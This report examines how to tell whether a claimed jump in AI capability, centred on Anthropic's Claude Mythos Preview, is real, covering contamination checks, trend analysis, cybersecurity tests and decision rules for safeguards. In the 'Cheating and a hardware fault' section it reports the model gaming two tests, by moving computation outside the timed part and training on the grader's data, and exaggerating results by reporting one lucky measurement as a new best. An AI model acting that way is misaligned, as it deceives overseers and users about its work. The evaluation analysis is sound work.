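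The cleanest test was USAMO 2026, which took place on March 21 and 22, after the model's training data ended. Mythos Preview attempted each of the six problems ten times. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the proofs in a neutral style, three models graded them, and the lowest grade counted. Two of the graders were Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview itself, but the third, Gemini, found no fault with 58 of the 60 proofs.

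Six problems is a small sample, and repeating them does not make it larger. But if the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 40 points across problems, the standard error of the average gap would be about 16 points, and an average gap of 55 points would be hard to attribute to luck.

An outside tester, whom Anthropic does not name, also gave both models an unpublished machine-learning problem. An early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Neither model could have memorised the solution, but five insights are too few to measure the size of the gain.

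### Cheating and a hardware fault

Mythos Preview cheated in two of Anthropic's AI research tests in ways that Anthropic had not seen before. In one, it moved the heavy calculation outside the timed part of the program. In the other, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, and people checked every run with a top score. On the version of Humanity's Last Exam with web access, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions and marked answers wrong if the model had looked them up.

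The model also exaggerated its results in ordinary use. After speeding up a program for an Anthropic employee, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code. It recorded one lucky measurement as a new best, so anyone who relied on its report would have overestimated the improvement.

Another fault had hidden part of the jump. Runs of a test that measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model had used different types of processor. Anthropic discovered this in June and re-ran the test on one type. Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 52 to 61 times and Opus 4.6's fell from 34 to 31 times, which raised the ratio between them from 1.5 to 2.

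### A bend in the trend

Anthropic's version of the ECI combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. By this measure, Anthropic's progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

The highest figure comes from placing the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, so it depends on a single two-month interval. It is a poor guide to the pace of research, because the ratio would have been about 2.9 if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later.

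Anthropic also ran a walk-forward test. For each earlier release date, it recalculated the whole index using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. This is a good way to check for false alarms, but Anthropic did not publish the results. Anthropic reported that the ratio was fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method.

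In its system card for Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic also reported how far both models were from the old trend line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it and Opus 4.7 only 1.0 point. The line rose about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend.

Later models help to show whether this was a single step or the start of faster progress. The scores below come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 and the later cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5:

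| Model | Month in 2026 | Score | 95% interval | Compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | Above |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 154.1 | Not reported | On the line |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 155.5 | Not reported | On the line |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | Above |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | Above |

The scores for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from a smaller set of 11 evaluations, on which Mythos Preview scored 158.3. Anthropic also recalculates the index each time, so small differences between rows mean little.

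Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher. Progress at the old pace would have produced a gain of about 2.3 points, compared with about 4 points at 1.86 times that pace and about 10 at 4.3 times. The result fits a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, which is how Anthropic interprets it. But the error bars extend about 4 points in either direction, so the result is strong evidence against only the fastest scenario.

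METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and considered the results consistent with a model roughly on trend. It said it could not use those tasks to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

Mythos Preview may have been above the trend because it was a larger model, as the blogger thezvi argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. That would explain why Opus 4.7 was not above it. Epoch AI's public index also shows only a small improvement between the two Opus models, from 156 for Opus 4.6 to 157 for Opus 4.7 (*Claude Opus 4.7*). But Opus 5 was above the old trend too, so the gain did not stay limited to the Mythos models. Anthropic does not see this as a further acceleration, but calls the picture inconclusive.

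### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A model could be well above the trend because earlier AI models had helped to build it. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress:

- The researchers responsible for the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The bend reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any AI help would have come from earlier models.
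- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a boost roughly ten times as large.
- Early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself shrank when Anthropic investigated them. In some cases, the model had carried out a method that a person had specified.

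The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic kept the details secret, so outsiders have to trust its account. The third depends on staff's impressions of their own productivity, which METR's first trial with software developers showed can be badly wrong. METR's later study inside Anthropic also points the other way. In it, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration since October 2025. That study covers a longer period, so the two conclusions do not directly contradict each other, and neither affects whether the jump was real.

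### Tests by outsiders

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version in March, and that only 5 of its 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR warned about estimates above 16 hours in May, when it added the model to its public chart.

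METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is inside the interval for Mythos Preview. The result is therefore compatible both with no improvement and with a time horizon more than four times as long, so it neither confirms the jump nor counts against it.

Cybersecurity tests gave a clearer result, after some confusion. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well models exploit known software weaknesses. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

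Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. The Decoder, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 did slightly better on simulated attacks on a company network. Epoch AI found two reasons such comparisons could mislead.

The first was that some testers had used an early checkpoint, a version saved before training was complete, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on AI policy, reports that AISI also found a substantial gap between the early and final versions. On one of AISI's simulated networks, the April version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. The sceptics' figures could therefore be correct but still be weak evidence about the model Anthropic had announced.

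The second reason was that many of the first tests were nearly saturated. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic gave it, on every attempt, so no model could have scored higher.

Epoch AI's estimate also has weaknesses. Much of the gain comes from four sets of tests, and Anthropic created one of them. For another of the four, Epoch AI had to assume what share of the tasks was solvable, although it found that other plausible values made little difference.

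Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on an old version of the Firefox browser, making 250 attempts from 50 starting points. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had since fixed, so even many successes could provide little independent evidence. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models, so its lead did not depend on those two bugs alone.

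### Vulnerabilities in real software

Finding an unknown weakness is a different skill from exploiting a known one, and Epoch AI knew of no good benchmark for it that still left models room to improve. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The Decoder reported that Mozilla fixed a record 423 security problems in Firefox in April.

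The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but spending rose at the same time. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. An organisation that searches several times as much code with an older model should also find more vulnerabilities. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same code and budget, then count the confirmed vulnerabilities each model finds.

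Reports from Glasswing partners were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model did not find entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said AI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but that total included work by OpenAI's models. Partners received free access, so they were not neutral judges.

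Some evidence suggests that older models were already good at this work. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised. However, recognising a vulnerability may be much easier than finding one if the model is given the relevant piece of code.

Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. One was a real vulnerability of low severity, and the other four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

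But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already scanned it. It may have had few flaws left to find, so even a much better model might have found only one. This made curl, like a saturated benchmark, a poor test for a jump in capability.

Epoch AI concluded that the practical advance was probably in checking and ranking vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves experts time even if the model finds no more flaws for the same money.

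An internal Anthropic test combines finding and exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview made the target program crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. In a later version of the test, Anthropic reported 80% for Mythos 5 and 38.5% for Opus 4.8. A Mythos model led both times, but the size of the lead depended heavily on the version of the test.

### Which parts of the claim held up

| Part of the claim | Result | Who ran the main checks |
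|---|---|---|
| Much better than Opus 4.6 at programming and mathematical proofs | Held up | Anthropic, with Gemini as one of the graders for the proofs |
| Much better at exploiting known weaknesses | Held up | AISI, Epoch AI and Anthropic |
| Finds more unknown weaknesses for the same money | Unclear | Glasswing partners and curl's maintainers, without equal budgets for an older model |
| Above the earlier trend in general ability | Probably, but by an uncertain amount | Anthropic |
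| AI did not cause the acceleration | Unclear | Anthropic, and later METR |

Anthropic ran all the contamination checks on the headline scores itself, but it also published unfavourable results, including the signs of memorisation, the cheating and the BrowseComp answers, which makes the rest more believable. Only Anthropic could search its training data. Outsiders with access to the model could have repeated the SWE-bench runs and the CharXiv test, and included Opus 4.6 in both, but most researchers never had that access. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public with extra safeguards, under the name Claude Fable 5, but tests of that model cannot show whether the April scores were correct.

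## Combining the checks and deciding when to act

Checks on the same jump often give mixed results, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview. People still have to decide whether to add safeguards or rely on the new model, usually before the slower checks finish. To do that, they need to estimate from the results how likely the jump is to be real, and to know how high that probability must be before they act.

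### How much one result should count

A result is strong evidence if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the jump is real) / P(result, if it is an artifact).

Suppose 80% of real jumps and 20% of artifacts persist on new questions. If a gain persists, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the earlier odds are multiplied by 4. Someone who started at even odds (50%) moves to 4 to 1 (80%). If an independent second check favours a real jump by 3 to 1, the odds rise to 12 to 1 (92%). But if the second check only repeats the first, its result was certain in advance, and the probability stays at 80%.

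Passing and failing the same check can provide evidence of very different strength. The best contamination detector in the experiments by Gwak and colleagues flagged 46% of the items a model had trained on and 5% of the others. A flag is therefore about 9 times as likely for a leaked item as for a clean one (0.46/0.05), while the absence of a flag is only 1.8 times as likely for a clean item as for a leaked one (0.95/0.54).

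Evaluators have to estimate most of these ratios by judgement, because the known cases don't show how often each check works. It helps to write the estimates down before seeing the results.

### Checks that share a blind spot

Two checks are independent here if, once we know whether the jump is real, the result of one doesn't help us predict the result of the other. Checks often aren't independent in this way, because a jump can be an artifact for several different reasons, and two checks may miss the same one.

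Suppose someone starts with the probabilities in the top row below. Each check targets one kind of artifact. The gain has a 10% chance of surviving a check if the targeted artifact caused it, and a 90% chance otherwise.

| Results so far | Real jump | Contamination | Better harness | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Gain remains on new questions | 64% | 4% | 19% | 13% |
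| It also remains on more new questions | 66% | 0.4% | 20% | 13% |
| Or it also remains with one harness for both models | 78% | 4% | 3% | 16% |

After the first result, another set of new questions raises the probability of a real jump by only 2 percentage points. The harness check raises it by 13, because it tests an explanation that new questions can't test.

These pairs of checks share a blind spot:

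| Pair | What both can miss |
|---|---|
| Private questions and new questions in the same style | Shallow generalization |
| Two searches of the training data for matching text | Reworded copies of test items |
| A repeat run and an item-by-item comparison, with the same grader | Faulty grading |
| A transcript review and re-grading on a clean machine | Memorised solutions |

Other pairs of checks complement each other, such as a transcript review with new questions, or a re-run of the original test with a control benchmark that has its own grader.

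Two organisations can also share a blind spot, as Anthropic and METR did when both used Anthropic's version of the ECI to measure the company's progress.

### How sure to be before acting

Let p be the probability that the jump is real, C_false the cost of acting on an artifact, and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a real jump. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

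p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a real jump does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A developer that gives a dangerous new ability even odds of being real should then add safeguards immediately, and use the checks to decide whether to remove them. One result that favours an artifact by 4 to 1 would lower the probability that the ability is real to 20%, so the safeguards should stay. If an independent result also favoured an artifact by 3 to 1, the probability would fall to 8%, and the developer could remove the safeguards.

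For a company that wants to replace its support staff with the model, a false alarm may be worse than a miss. If it is nine times as bad, acting makes sense only if the jump is more than 90% likely to be real. If the developer and this company agreed that the likelihood was 80%, it would make sense for the developer to act and the company to wait.

C_miss should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If safeguards would stop half of the harm, the bar in the developer's case rises from 10% to 18%. But rough estimates are often good enough. Whether a miss is 5 or 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is below 20%, so someone who thinks the jump is 50% likely to be real should act.

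### When to wait for another check

Waiting for a check makes sense only if some result would change the decision. Suppose a company thinks a jump is 60% likely to be real, and that acting on an artifact or ignoring a real jump would each cost it $100,000. Because the two mistakes cost the same, the company would act whenever the probability is above 50%. It would therefore act now, at an expected cost of $40,000. But it could first run a check that 80% of real jumps and 20% of artifacts pass. A pass would raise the probability to 86% and a fail would lower it to 27%, so the company would act only after a pass. Its expected cost from mistakes would fall to $20,000, so waiting is worthwhile if the check and the delay together cost less than $20,000.

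If a miss would instead cost $900,000, the bar is 10%, and the company would act even if the jump failed the check. It should therefore act now without waiting for the result. It should still run the check, because after one failure, another independent failure of the same strength would lower the probability to 9%, below the bar.

Being able to undo an action also lowers the bar for taking it. Suppose permanently restricting a model needlessly would do as much harm as missing a real danger, which puts the bar at 50%. If the developer could instead lift the restriction after a month of testing, and that month did only a ninth as much harm, the bar would fall to 10%. By contrast, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) because it mistook a dangerous jump for an artifact cannot take them back.

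### Stopping a test early

Evaluators who keep looking at the results and stop when they like the answer will make more errors than their statistics suggest. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after every observation, and stops when it reaches an upper or a lower limit:

upper limit = (1 − β) / α

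lower limit = β / (1 − α),

where α is the accepted chance of calling an artifact real and β the accepted chance of dismissing a real jump. If both are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

Suppose an old model solves 50% of a large set of new tasks, and evaluators want to know whether the new model solves 60% or is no better. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) and each failure by 0.8 (0.4/0.5). The sequential test would need about 130 tasks on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 265. The evaluators should put the tasks in random order, because a run of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

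The two limits don't have to be symmetrical. For a dangerous ability, an evaluator might accept a 10% chance of a false alarm but only a 1% chance of a miss. The evaluator would then accept the jump at odds of about 10 to 1 in its favor, but dismiss it only at odds of about 90 to 1 against it.

Wald's limits can also apply to a series of different checks, provided each likelihood ratio is adjusted for overlap with earlier checks. Independent ratios of 4 and 3 multiply to 12, which is below the upper limit of 19, so testing would continue. In the meantime, the cost rule determines whether to keep safeguards on.

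### An order for the checks

The schedule below combines the evidence on what each check catches, how long it takes and what it costs. It is not an established protocol.

| When | Checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Write down the starting odds and the cost of each mistake. Calculate the margin of error. Compare the two models' harnesses, budgets and numbers of attempts. Read transcripts of tasks that only the new model passed. | Whether to add safeguards that are easy to remove |
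| First week | Run both models in the same setup, then on new or altered questions. Audit the graders and a sample of both models' passes. Screen the transcripts for cheating. | Whether to tighten or relax the safeguards, and whether to try the model on real work |
| First quarter | Add control benchmarks from other makers. Ask experts to review finished work. Give outside testers access. Start a randomised comparison of the old and new models. | Whether to stand down, or to make changes that are hard to undo |

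An early result can make later checks unnecessary. If the old model matches the new one when given the same harness and budget, there is no jump left to explain.

### What developers have done

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards before it knew whether they were necessary. Its safety policy requires protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

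The policy sets a low bar for acting, because Anthropic has to apply the stronger protections unless it has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. With Opus 4, Anthropic also limited the harm a false alarm would do. The new filters blocked a narrow range of answers, at first only about biological weapons, and the company could remove them if later tests showed that the model did not need them. It expected the filters to block some legitimate requests and to use a moderate amount of extra computing power.

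Fourteen months later, the company still had no firm answer for its newer models. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic says it "conservatively treated" earlier models as having crossed a similar threshold, and notes that the exact answer matters less once safeguards are in place. It also skipped expert testing and trials with human participants for Opus 5, because the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. This is reasonable if those checks would not have changed the decision. But a company that will keep its safeguards anyway has little reason to find out whether it needs them, so a false alarm could go uncorrected for years.

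Sometimes a brief delay is enough for a useful check. Anthropic saw early signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable, so it held back an early version for a 24-hour review before most of its staff could use it. The review was meant to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main danger levels. Models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. It first treated a model as having reached that level in February 2026. In March, GPT-5.4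 became its first general-purpose model with the corresponding safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

OpenAI moved even faster with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of test results, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. A model with this capability could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company encrypted saved versions of the model and monitored its use for unauthorised actions.

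The later checks confirmed the alarm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These tests are especially good evidence against contamination because nobody had published the flaws.

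On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), with its most advanced hacking abilities available only to a smaller group. If OpenAI had waited for proof, its staff could have used a model with Critical capability under weaker controls for more than three weeks. The precautions also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and OpenAI expected the new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

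### How long outside testers get

Outside testers have often had less time than OpenAI took to confirm its own alarm. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists published access times, which an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked. AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did not formally assess Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop its experiments. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks.

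Some testers have had longer access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies reported the longest continuous access they had given testers before a release: two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. These figures are maximums, so testers usually get less time.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that more time and access would reduce errors in both directions, because testers could repeat runs, fix faults and design tests for the particular model. Three days may be enough to repeat an existing test, but hardly enough to write new questions and check their difficulty. If testers find no dangerous ability in that time, the likelihood ratio may be close to 1, because they could easily have missed one.

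The timing of outside testing matters as well as its length. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months.

This began to change in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes those agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

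### False alarms and missed jumps

A low threshold for acting produces many false alarms, even if people judge the odds perfectly. Nine in ten jumps with a 10% chance of being real will turn out not to be. After repeated false alarms, people may ignore a real warning, and customers may leave if safeguards keep interrupting their work.

These losses belong in C_false. If they triple C_false, a miss becomes three times as bad as a false alarm instead of nine, and the threshold for acting rises from 10% to 25%. A company can limit the loss of trust by saying only that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra, and by publishing what it later finds. It can also take many precautions without a public warning.

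But people have mostly underestimated recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

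Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median estimate was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

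Todd says he made errors because he assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might slow down again and underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. He now regards a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

This record is a good reason not to dismiss a score just because it is above the forecasts. But the missed forecasts are not independent pieces of evidence, because one period of unexpectedly fast progress made many of them wrong at once. Forecasters also got some things right. Most expected no large effects on employment or the economy by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none.

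The record is also little help in judging whether a particular score is contaminated or comes from a faulty grader. It mainly affects the starting odds. Suppose someone uses it to raise the starting probability of a real jump from 25% to 50%. A check that favours a real jump by 4 to 1 would then bring the probability to 80% instead of 57%. That would change the decision for a company with a bar of 70%, but not for one with a bar of 10% or 90%.
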